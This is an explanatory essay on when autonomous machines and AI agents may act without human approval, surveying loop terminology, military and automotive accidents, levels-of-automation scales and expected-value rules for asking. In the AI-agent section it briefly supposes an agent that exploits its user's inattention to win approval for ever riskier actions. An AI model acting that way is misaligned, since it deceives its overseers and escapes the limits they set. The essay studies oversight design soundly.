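# When autonomous machines may act without human approval: the ethical frameworks

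## Approval, veto and supervision: what it means for a machine to act alone

Machines now take actions that only people used to take. A car brakes by itself, a missile battery picks out an incoming rocket and launches an interceptor, and an AI agent (software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or making purchases) sends an email in its owner's name. Ethicists, militaries and lawmakers have built several frameworks for deciding whether a machine may do such things without a person's consent, which is a separate question from whether it can do them well. The frameworks share a small vocabulary, much of it from control engineering and the debate over autonomous weapons. People use these terms so loosely that two experts can agree that a system has "a human in the loop" and mean incompatible things, so the terms need defining first.

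### Automation, capability and permission

Automation is the simplest of the terms. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked for more than 35 years on the US Army's Patriot air defence system and similar weapons. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) uses the word for mechanical or electronic devices that observe, process information, decide or exert effort in place of a person.

Autonomy is harder to define because the word covers at least three ideas. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) separate the machine's relationship with its human controller, its complexity, and the task it performs, which can vary independently. A toaster and a landmine both work by a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once activated, but their tasks carry very different risks. A robot that taught itself to walk is far more complex than either, yet its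 owner could still require it to stop and ask before each step.

For questions of consent, the relationship between person and machine matters most, and that relationship is largely about permission. Autonomy in this sense is the extent to which a machine *may* select and carry out actions without a person consenting to each one. Capability is what the machine can do, whether or not it is permitted. The two can differ greatly. The Patriot missile system already had an automatic mode when the Army fielded it in January 1984, but the Army told crews not to use it. Its makers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a short-lived defence against nuclear missiles. Crews first switched it on in combat in the Gulf War of the early 1990s, against Iraqi Scud missiles.

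Permission comes in two forms. An approval is a person's consent to one action before the machine carries it out, such as confirming a payment that an AI agent proposes. A prior authorization covers a class of actions within stated limits, such as paying any bill under fifty dollars. Under a prior authorization, the machine usually determines which cases belong to the class. A commander who permits a battery to fire at ballistic missiles has in practice permitted it to fire at whatever its software classifies as a ballistic missile.

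### Four arrangements, told apart by silence

If the operator falls asleep at the console and the machine stays idle, the operator was in the loop. If the machine goes ahead, the operator was on the loop or out of it. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) likewise distinguishes a machine that stops and waits for a positive human action (human in the loop) from one that does not wait (human on the loop).

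| Arrangement | What the person can do | When | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve or refuse the action | Before it happens, while the machine waits | The action does not happen |
| Human on the loop | Stop or override the machine | While it acts, or in a short window beforehand | The action goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing about this particular action | Only before activation or after the event | The action goes ahead |
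| Human in command | Decide whether, where and for what people use the system | Before deployment and at any later review | The system keeps running on the terms last set |

A Patriot crew can switch between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize an engagement before the battery fires. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts it. Slides on the Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these management by consent and management by exception. Supervised modes like the second are common in defensive weapons. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had them in 2015, for attacks that come too fast for a person to respond.

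Human in command applies at a different level from the other three arrangements. A hospital board that decides which wards may use a medication robot is in command of it, even if nurses are out of the loop for every delivery. A single system can also combine arrangements. It may act alone on routine cases and hand the decision to a person when a stated condition is met, which engineers call escalation.

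Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" differ. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, classes a weapon that selects its own targets but needs human approval before attacking as "on the loop". Scharre and Horowitz would class the same weapon as "in the loop", because it stops and waits for approval. The first classification depends on who picks the target, and the second on whether the machine can proceed without an answer. Both criteria are reasonable, but a defence ministry that promises to keep a human in the loop could keep its promise under one definition and break it under the other. The second criterion has the advantage that an outsider can check it by leaving a request unanswered and seeing whether the machine acts.

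### Which loop?

The "loop" is a control loop, the cycle in which a system observes something, makes sense of it, decides and acts. Any real operation contains many such cycles, some nested inside others. A British training card, Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, written in collaboration with the UK's defence research laboratory, uses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, to illustrate the problem this creates. The pilot finds a radar track, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the track and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch, but nobody is in the loop for the guidance.

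An operator's control over a drone can take three forms in one flight. Suppose an operator must press a button to launch the drone, then watches it fly its route and can turn it back, and then loses contact in the last seconds while an onboard seeker steers it to the target. The operator was in the loop for launch, on the loop for navigation and out of the loop for final guidance. A manufacturer who advertises the human approval at launch and a campaigner who denounces the lack of human control at the end could both be describing this drone truthfully. Control of a self-driving car can also be divided, since the car may handle every turn while the passenger still chooses the destination.

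Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying the task. For weapons alone, they list acquiring, tracking, identifying and prioritizing targets, aiming, selecting, timing the shot, homing and detonation. According to the British card, human involvement can also change during an operation, so a label that was right at take-off may be wrong ten minutes later. Some writers have responded with more terms, such as "over the loop", "beside the loop" and "after the loop", but these help little unless writers specify which loop they mean.

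Governments run into this ambiguity when they make promises. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement for autonomous weapons that US policy does not contain. *Principles into Practice* finds only one commitment of that kind in US defence strategy and policy. That commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, specifies which actions require a human in the loop, namely those critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

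### What the person adds to the computation

The silence test shows who can block an action, but not how much the person shapes it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and lawyers, try to define that influence precisely. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate. An oracle machine runs like an ordinary program, except that at certain points it sends a question to an outside source and continues once it receives an answer. In their model, the outside source is a person. If *T* is the machine and *f* is the function that gives the person's answer to each question, the combined system is *T* with *f* supplying the answers.

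Many questions a machine could put to a person make no difference to its output, so Chiodo and colleagues count a query as *real* only if the computation branches at that point and at least two branches have different sets of possible outputs. The person may also answer any query with an emergency-stop symbol, which halts the machine with no output. Stopping in this way does not count as one of the possible outputs.

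From this they derive three kinds of setup. In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries, so its output depends only on its input (it computes a total function), and the person can only let that output through or stop it. In an *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real query and then halts, giving the person's answer as its output (a many-one reduction). In an *involved interaction*, it asks more than one real query, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, and continues computing between them (a Turing reduction). Their example is a route planner. Showing the driver one route to accept or reject is trivial monitoring. Letting the driver pick from several routes is an endpoint action, and working out the times, stops and type of route together with the driver is an involved interaction.

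An AI agent that shows its user one drafted command and waits for a yes has a human in the loop by the silence test, but the formalism classes this as trivial monitoring. The formalism covers only what the person's answer can change, so it treats an approval prompt and a veto button alike. The silence test distinguishes them, but it covers only what happens when the person doesn't answer. A proper description of an arrangement needs to include both.

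Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. Every real query exposes some of what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones, and the person can bring in values that the machine lacks. This seems right about potential, but in practice more questions also tire the person, and a long exchange makes it harder to tell whose input caused the harm, as they acknowledge. They also accept that a person who can only stop the machine still contributes crucially to safety. That role is less demanding, too, since spotting a bad route is easier than planning a good one.

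People, unlike oracles, are also limited in the questions they can practically answer. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be mathematically equivalent to a single list of 2^20 (just over a million) options, but no driver will read that list. The classification is also hard to check from outside, because a machine can ask many questions and ignore the answers.

### Where the labels strain

The time a person has to veto a machine's action can be shorter than human reaction time. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, with an Uber employee at the wheel to take over if needed. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the official crash investigation. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and for the next 4.1 seconds misclassified the pedestrian as another vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision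 with 1.5 seconds left and first warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, about the length of a human reaction. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit.

If the time for a veto starts at the warning, the driver was out of the loop, because no person could have noticed, judged and acted in the time left. But a person watching the road might have braked without any warning. This driver had been looking down for the last six seconds before impact, after 19 minutes in which the car had required nothing of the driver. Whether the driver had a real chance to veto therefore depends on how much unprompted attention we can fairly expect of a supervisor, which is partly an empirical question about human vigilance.

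Weapons leave operators even less time to decide. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that many of the close-in systems that protect ships and bases take around six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. It argues that at such speeds a required approval becomes a time-limited veto. If silence may mean a missile hits the ship, training will push operators to approve unless something looks wrong. The approval then works much as a veto would, although an operator who doesn't respond still blocks the launch.

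A supervisor can also run out of time by watching too many machines. If one person watches fifty delivery robots and each crosses a road once a minute, the supervisor has 1.2 seconds per crossing. The supervisor is on the loop for the fleet, because one button can halt all of it, but out of the loop for nearly every crossing. Some weapons already leave less time per decision. The Russian S-400 has an estimated response time of 9 to 10 seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, so a lone operator checking every target within one response would have roughly a quarter of a second for each.

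Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) goes further and casts doubt on whether any one person can oversee a complex system's sensors, data and software together. It contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm of nuclear attack to be false. He had 30 minutes and understood the limits of his equipment. Hawley shares much of this pessimism but still sees a place for loose supervision, because operators who insisted on judging each target during a mass missile attack would be overwhelmed and the defence would fail.

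A person may also have to approve an action without being able to see the grounds for it. On July 3, 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. People made the decision to fire. The ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate altitude data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would, yet the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces part of the error to the display, which did not show how fast an altitude was changing. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times in their heads or on scratch pads, during combat. An engineer at the contractor had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s but was overruled. The crew were in the loop by the silence test, which does not consider whether they could readily tell that the aircraft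 was climbing. Advocates of "meaningful human control" want to add a requirement that addresses this gap, though they disagree about what it should include.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

All of these difficulties arose in one incident during the Iraq war. Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the Patriot crew. The system interrogated the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and launched the missile.

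It is hard to establish whether the crew were in the loop or on it. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the launch. But Hawley blames both of that year's Patriot shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". The distinction may not have mattered much. The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still in transit, and the Army had trained them to react fast and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence also lists "autonomous" operation among the contributing factors, by which it means only that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters.

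The shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 in the following weeks is the more instructive case. After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This turned a veto into something close to an approval, because the batteries could not fire until someone ordered a launcher to be readied. Then a false ballistic missile track appeared. *Machine Failing* attributes it to Patriot radars that were operating close together and following the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he only wanted to prepare. He did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode and that the first launcher to become ready would fire. The interceptor fired at the false track hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

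That shot does not meet the definition of human approval. The director's order removed the last barrier to firing, but he didn't know that and had consented to something else. The battery fired under the prior authorization implied by leaving it in automatic mode. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning showed hindsight bias.

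Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them successful against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. (*Machine Failing* gets 25 percent by counting 12 engagements, including one in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked onto it.) None of the nine missiles did any damage, and the Defense Science Board called the missile defence a substantial success. It also noted that the nine engagements took place amid some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by this much, a classifier that is very rarely wrong can still cause the deaths of friendly crews.

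The Air Force responded by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring specific authorization for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule in effect removed the Patriot from combat. By luck, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley agreed that soldiers should make the final decision, but by 2017 he doubted that people can supervise such systems reliably at all, and complained that the military's requirement of "positive human control" often meant little more than a "warm body" at the console.

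No one clearly chose the arrangement that failed. Hawley's 2007 report describes how the Patriot's crews moved gradually from manual control to supervision over 25 years, as the Army added automation to meet new threats. *Machine Failing* traces the problem to a 1985 software contract under which operators could try out the system only when it was too late to change the design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. If so, the people who decide how much a machine does alone are often engineers and procurement officials who will never operate it and may not realize they are making that decision. The frameworks are attempts to make the choice explicit by specifying which arrangement is permissible for a given action,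 machine and setting, and who has the right to decide.

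## Scales that grade how much a machine does alone

The oldest attempt to make that choice explicit came from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer can share control of a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms, and graded the possible arrangements in ten levels. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter a popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

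Machines in their field already fit that notion poorly. At MIT, a student was building a control system that let a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box at the press of a button. The arm gave the nut a half turn, pulled on it, measured the resistance and tried again if the nut still held. The operator had written the program, could stop it with another button, and could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. Calling this arm "automated" is accurate but leaves out what the operator can still do.

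### Ten levels for one decision

Most readers know the levels from the condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which also introduced a newer model. The table below paraphrases the condensed version and adds the silence test.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
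| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
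| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

A person must approve the machine's action at level 5, can veto it at level 6, and learns of it only afterwards at level 7. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a small shop. At level 5, a refund waits until the owner approves it. At level 6, it goes out at noon unless she objects, and at level 7 she reads about it afterwards. Level 6 gives her more control than level 7 only to the extent that she has a real chance to object. If she spends the morning on a plane and can't respond, both levels produce the same refund.

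The scale measures different things at different levels, although numbering them from 1 to 10 implies a single quantity. Levels 2 to 4 grade how much of the choosing the computer does. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the person's silence counts as consent, and levels 7 to 9 grade what the person finds out. Some ordinary arrangements therefore have no number of their own. An agent might offer the shop owner three possible refunds and send the middle one if she doesn't pick, which combines level 3 with level 6. An agent that acts alone but whose refunds can be cancelled for a week counts as level 7, the same as one whose refunds are final, because the scale doesn't measure reversibility.

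A higher level can also keep the owner's consent but reduce what she contributes. At level 3 she picks from a few options, and at level 5 she can only accept or refuse one. She is in the loop at both levels, but in Chiodo and colleagues' terms her role changes from an endpoint action to trivial monitoring.

### A level for each function

The ten levels mainly describe a decision, but a machine often influences people well before they decide. The Patriot crew of 2003 launched the missile at the Tornado themselves, but a label that covers only the launch leaves out that their display had already shown the aircraft as a weapon.

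Parasuraman and colleagues divide a machine's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

A hospital pump that gives morphine to a patient after surgery can serve as an illustration.

- **Acquiring information.** A nurse can count the patient's breaths every hour, or sensors can record breathing and blood oxygen continuously.
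- **Analysing it.** The nurse can look at the readings and judge whether the patient is getting too much morphine, or software can calculate a trend and predict trouble.
- **Selecting an action.** This is where the ten levels fit best. The pump might recommend a smaller dose (level 4), set one once the nurse confirms it (level 5), or set one in two minutes unless she objects (level 6).
- **Carrying it out.** A motor can push the plunger, or the nurse can give an injection by hand.

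Two pumps may both require a nurse's approval, but one shows her the raw readings while the other shows only a green or red light. She has the same formal power over both, but the second gives her little evidence for disagreeing with the software.

In the model's design procedure, designers decide which functions to automate and choose a provisional level for each. They then revise any level that would make the people who work with the system perform worse. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) names four areas to examine as the primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness (how well the operator understands what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions could cause, and Parasuraman adds how easily the system fits in with other systems. If a provisional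 level does badly on these, the designers change it and go through the criteria again.

For the pump, workload is the one primary criterion that favours a higher level of automation, because a nurse with eight patients who must confirm every dose will spend much of her shift doing so. The other three count against it. If the pump changes doses without alerting her, she won't know what the patient has received when something goes wrong. After months of sensible proposals, she may confirm the next one without looking at the patient. And if she never works out a dose herself, she may do it badly when the pump breaks.

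These worries are old in aviation. A 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that poorly designed automation can raise workload when it is already high, such as during take-off and landing, and lower it when it is already low, such as when a pilot switches on the autopilot in cruise. The standard says people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and it requires users to keep an active role at every level of automation. It also forbids designs that erode people's skills so much that they could no longer recover from an emergency.

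What the pump may do alone then depends mostly on the secondary criteria. Suppose a finger sensor sometimes slips off and falsely reports low oxygen. If the pump reacts by pausing the morphine, the patient is in pain until a nurse comes. If some other faulty reading leads it to raise the dose, the patient could stop breathing. A sensible design might let the pump pause by itself and tell the nurse afterwards (level 7) but make it wait for her approval before any increase (level 5). So even a separate level for "selecting an action" is too coarse for this pump, which needs one level for pausing and another for increasing. Calling the consequences of a mistake secondary also seems odd when the question is whether a machine needs permission. The ranking makes more sense for the model's original purpose, which was to help design automation that people can work with.

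### Does more automation mean less control?

On a single scale from human control to computer automation, a machine can gain autonomy only if a person loses control. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls this idea "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and admits that he had repeated it in his own textbook. He argues that designers came to think they had to pick a point on the scale, with full automation as the goal. He quotes a 2012 report in which the Defense Science Board called the levels attractive but "unproductive" as a basis for planning development, and he finds the same trade-off in the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

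Shneiderman replaces the single scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, each running from low to high. Clocks, mousetraps and landmines are low on both. Playing the piano is high in human control and low in automation, and people like it that way. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and leave people little control, because they must act faster than a person could. For most complex tasks, he wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. His example is a phone camera, which sets focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user previews the picture and can touch the screen to change the focus.

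He also works through four designs for a pump that gives pain relief:

- A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control.
- An automated pump picks the dose from sensor data and the time of day, but its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
- A trigger lets the patient ask for more, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a cap on the total over 1 to 4 hours.
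- The design he prefers combines the trigger with sensors and machine learning that adjust the dose to the patient and the disease. It explains the limits to the patient, and a control centre in the hospital watches over hundreds of pumps.

None of the ten levels covers a machine that blocks a person's action, as the pump's lockout does when the patient squeezes the trigger too soon. Such interlocks are common. Shneiderman mentions jet engines whose reverse thrusters engage only after a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. He thinks too much human control or too much automation can kill people. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor for the angle of the wing to the airflow. Its designers believed MCAS could not fail, left it out of the manual, and did not train pilots to override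 it.

The FAA standard is stricter about machine vetoes. It advises against automation that can block users' actions without giving them an override, unless the user has too little time to decide. Under that rule, the lockout seems to be a fault if the user is the patient, but acceptable if the user is the nurse and she can reset it. Neither the line nor the square determines whose control should count.

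One defense of the levels against Shneiderman's criticism comes from Sheridan himself, who says in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the original report was never intended to guide design. As Shneiderman notes, Sheridan had already remarked in 2000 that people took the levels more seriously than expected. This excuses the report but doesn't help anyone using the scale for design today.

A better reply is that Shneiderman means something different by control. In the phone example, the user controls the photograph and the camera controls the focus. The trade-off remains for the focus itself, because at any moment either the camera or the user chooses the focus point. The apparent combination of high automation and high control may therefore be a good division of many small tasks between user and machine, which the four-function model lets designers describe. Some actions are harder to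 divide. If a weapons battery must wait for a person before it fires, the time that person takes delays the shot, whatever the interface. Shneiderman seems to accept this, since he lists defensive weapons with airbags among the machines that leave no time for human control.

His charge that the four-function model also treats full automation as the goal seems unfair. Parasuraman and colleagues say that automation changes people's work and can impose new demands on them, and their procedure can just as well recommend a low level of automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, calls the result a trade-off model and defends it against doubts about its use in design, though he claims only that refinements can answer some of those doubts.

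Still, Shneiderman is right that a clear display, a preview, an undo button and a working override all give a person more control without making the machine do any less. These features matter for permission, and a designer who thinks only in levels may overlook them. The weakness of his square is that it lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, which he lists as future work. For now, a product's position on it depends on the judgment of the person placing it.

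### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Both the ten levels and the four functions suit a machine that faces one decision at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of small steps towards a goal that its user described in a sentence, and it may also draw up the plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore grades the user's role over the whole task. Its example is a single agent whose AI model, tools and working environment stay the same. The user always asks for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, and only the user's role changes.

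| Level | The user is | What the user does | In the research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work, and calls on the agent for help | Chooses the reports to read while the agent suggests searches and writes summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Keeps the data analysis and gives the agent the reading |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but works through the agent | Tells the agent which literature to explore further |
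| 4 | Approver | Deals with obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Supplies a password and confirms the format of the report |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only shut the agent off | Receives the finished report |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user in both. Feng and colleagues separate them by the kind of input the agent requests. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent may request the user's preferences for it. A level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and requests only approval, offering alternatives if the user declines.

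"Approver" is a somewhat misleading name for level 4, because the agent does most things without asking. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, such as anything that involves a login screen, and the agent does the rest on its own judgment. This is broad prior authorization with escalation for a few cases. An agent that had to consult its user before each action would count as having low autonomy, even if the user always said yes.

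The observer's only control at level 5 is an emergency switch that stops everything. Because of that switch, the observer counts as on the loop under the silence test. But an observer who sees the agent using a bad dataset can only end the whole project or let the mistake stand.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes it a design decision. They argue that agents do not inevitably become more autonomous as they become more capable, contrary to a common assumption. A very capable agent can regularly stop to consult its user, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may process figures in the background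 all day without supervision. Another agent may have dozens of tools but check with its user before using them. A developer worried about an agent can therefore limit its tools or, separately, limit how long it works alone.

This seems right as an account of who is responsible for an agent's autonomy. Developers can't say that an agent sends emails unsupervised because it has become good at writing them. In practice, autonomy and capability are harder to separate, as Feng and colleagues partly concede when they say that capability can influence autonomy. A level 4 agent has to recognize which of its actions are consequential, and they doubt that it can do so reliably. A developer can decide that an agent should ask before doing anything serious, but the agent can follow that rule only if it recognizes which actions are serious. They also suggest that an agent with aims contrary to its user's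 could take advantage of the user's inattention and gradually win approval for riskier actions, so that its actual level of autonomy would differ from the one it was designed to have.

### What an autonomy certificate would certify

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies, such as government institutes, non-profit organizations or companies, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, or moved it to a different environment,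 the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

The certificate would set an upper limit on how independently the agent behaves. It would not certify that the agent is safe or good at its job, though a developer could use it as part of a wider argument for safety. A hospital might be more willing to use an agent that it knows will consult a doctor before acting. Developers who combine several agents could also use certificates to predict how the agents will work together. Agents that are all at level 1 would each wait for someone to give them work, while people may find a system made up only of level 5 agents hard to steer or audit.

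Limiting an agent to a low level of autonomy can look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues point out that company safety frameworks used an agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue, as a threshold for risk. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another needs a single click from its user. Only the first crosses the threshold, but the risks are similar because a click is easy to get.

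Their proposed test, which they call an assisted evaluation, also has a problem. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user involvement. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the testers let a user give approvals (level 4), then advice (level 3), and so on. The agent's level is the first one at which it reaches that rate.

This test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to permission. Suppose an incompetent agent never asks anyone anything and deletes the wrong files. It fails the unassisted round, so the testers move it down the scale, even though its developer built it to run alone. A cautious agent fails the same round because it stops to wait for an answer. Testers need to distinguish these two agents before certifying either as "no higher than level 3". The silence test would do this more directly, since its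 result doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the task.

### From a level to a reason

Even a perfect test would establish only which arrangement an agent works under. Level 6 covers both a calendar program that books a meeting after thirty seconds unless its owner objects and a pump that raises a morphine dose after thirty seconds unless a nurse objects. Most people would accept the first but not the second, because of the harm a mistake could cause, whether someone could undo it, and how likely the owner or nurse is to notice in time. The definition of level 6 includes none of these factors.

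Feng and colleagues call their sketches of the five levels descriptive and do not recommend a level for the research task. When they ask whether anyone should build level 5 agents, they look for reasons outside the scale. They suggest such an agent might be justified if users would introduce errors that it would avoid, or if it runs in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

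Parasuraman and colleagues go further towards a recommendation, describing their model as an "objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. Researchers can measure a nurse's workload or how often she misses a faulty reading, but these measurements cannot determine how many missed readings a hospital should accept in return for a lighter workload. Because the patient bears the risk of making the nurse's work easier, the choice also involves fairness between them, which the model's criteria do not cover.

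The FAA standard lists levels of automation, but a separate clause requires users to stay in command, because they are ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. Someone could dispute either reason. If a machine fails less often than the person in command of it, its fallibility alone is a weak argument for keeping the person there, and the case depends more on responsibility. People who agree about the machine's level could still disagree about this, because the dispute is over what people owe one another and how much harm mistakes do.

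## When asking is worth its cost: expected-value rules

Expected-value rules use one scale to compare very different mistakes, such as wrongly booking a meeting and wrongly raising a morphine dose. For each option, designers score how good or bad each possible outcome would be, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. The machine then takes the option with the highest total, which may be to act, ask first or do nothing.

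### Two thresholds for an email assistant

A classic version of the rule comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook's mail and calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

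Horvitz scores each outcome from 0 to 1. The scores in this table are made up to show how the rule works.

| | The user wants an appointment | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment. Acting is worth *p* on average, doing nothing is worth 0.4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 0.6. More generally, let *B* be the benefit of a wanted action and *L* the loss from an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting beats doing nothing when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to:

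*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

In the table, *L* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.6, which again gives 0.6. If the loss were 99 times the benefit, the machine would have to be more than 99 percent sure before acting.

When LookOut can also ask, it needs two thresholds instead of one. Asking is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants, so LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when *p* is above 0.8.

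The thresholds change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen. If that raises the score for an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 80 to 60 percent. The threshold rises when the user is deep in another task. LookOut let users set either the scores or the two thresholds themselves. It could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

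*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The penalty is 20 points for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, these penalties imply that the robot should execute it when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95 percent), refuse when that probability is below 40 percent, and ask in between. Raising the penalty for an unsafe execution to 100 points moves the first threshold to about 99 percent. Derner describes the penalties as a statement of the operator's preferences, so two operators with the same robot could reasonably choose different thresholds.

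### A reviewer who misses things

LookOut's users knew whether they wanted an appointment, but people who approve an AI agent's commands often don't know whether a command is safe. For such agents, the rule also has to include how accurately approvers judge safety.

Suppose an agent proposes a command to clean up a company's server. The rule needs six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the command is right.
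- *B* is its benefit if it is right.
- *L* is the loss if it is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of asking.
- *d* is the share of bad commands that the reviewer catches.
- *f* is the share of good commands that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Doing nothing is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

Acting: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Asking: *p*(1 − *f*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking beats acting when:

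(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c* + *pfB*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents on average. The right side is the cost of asking plus the benefit lost when the reviewer refuses good commands.

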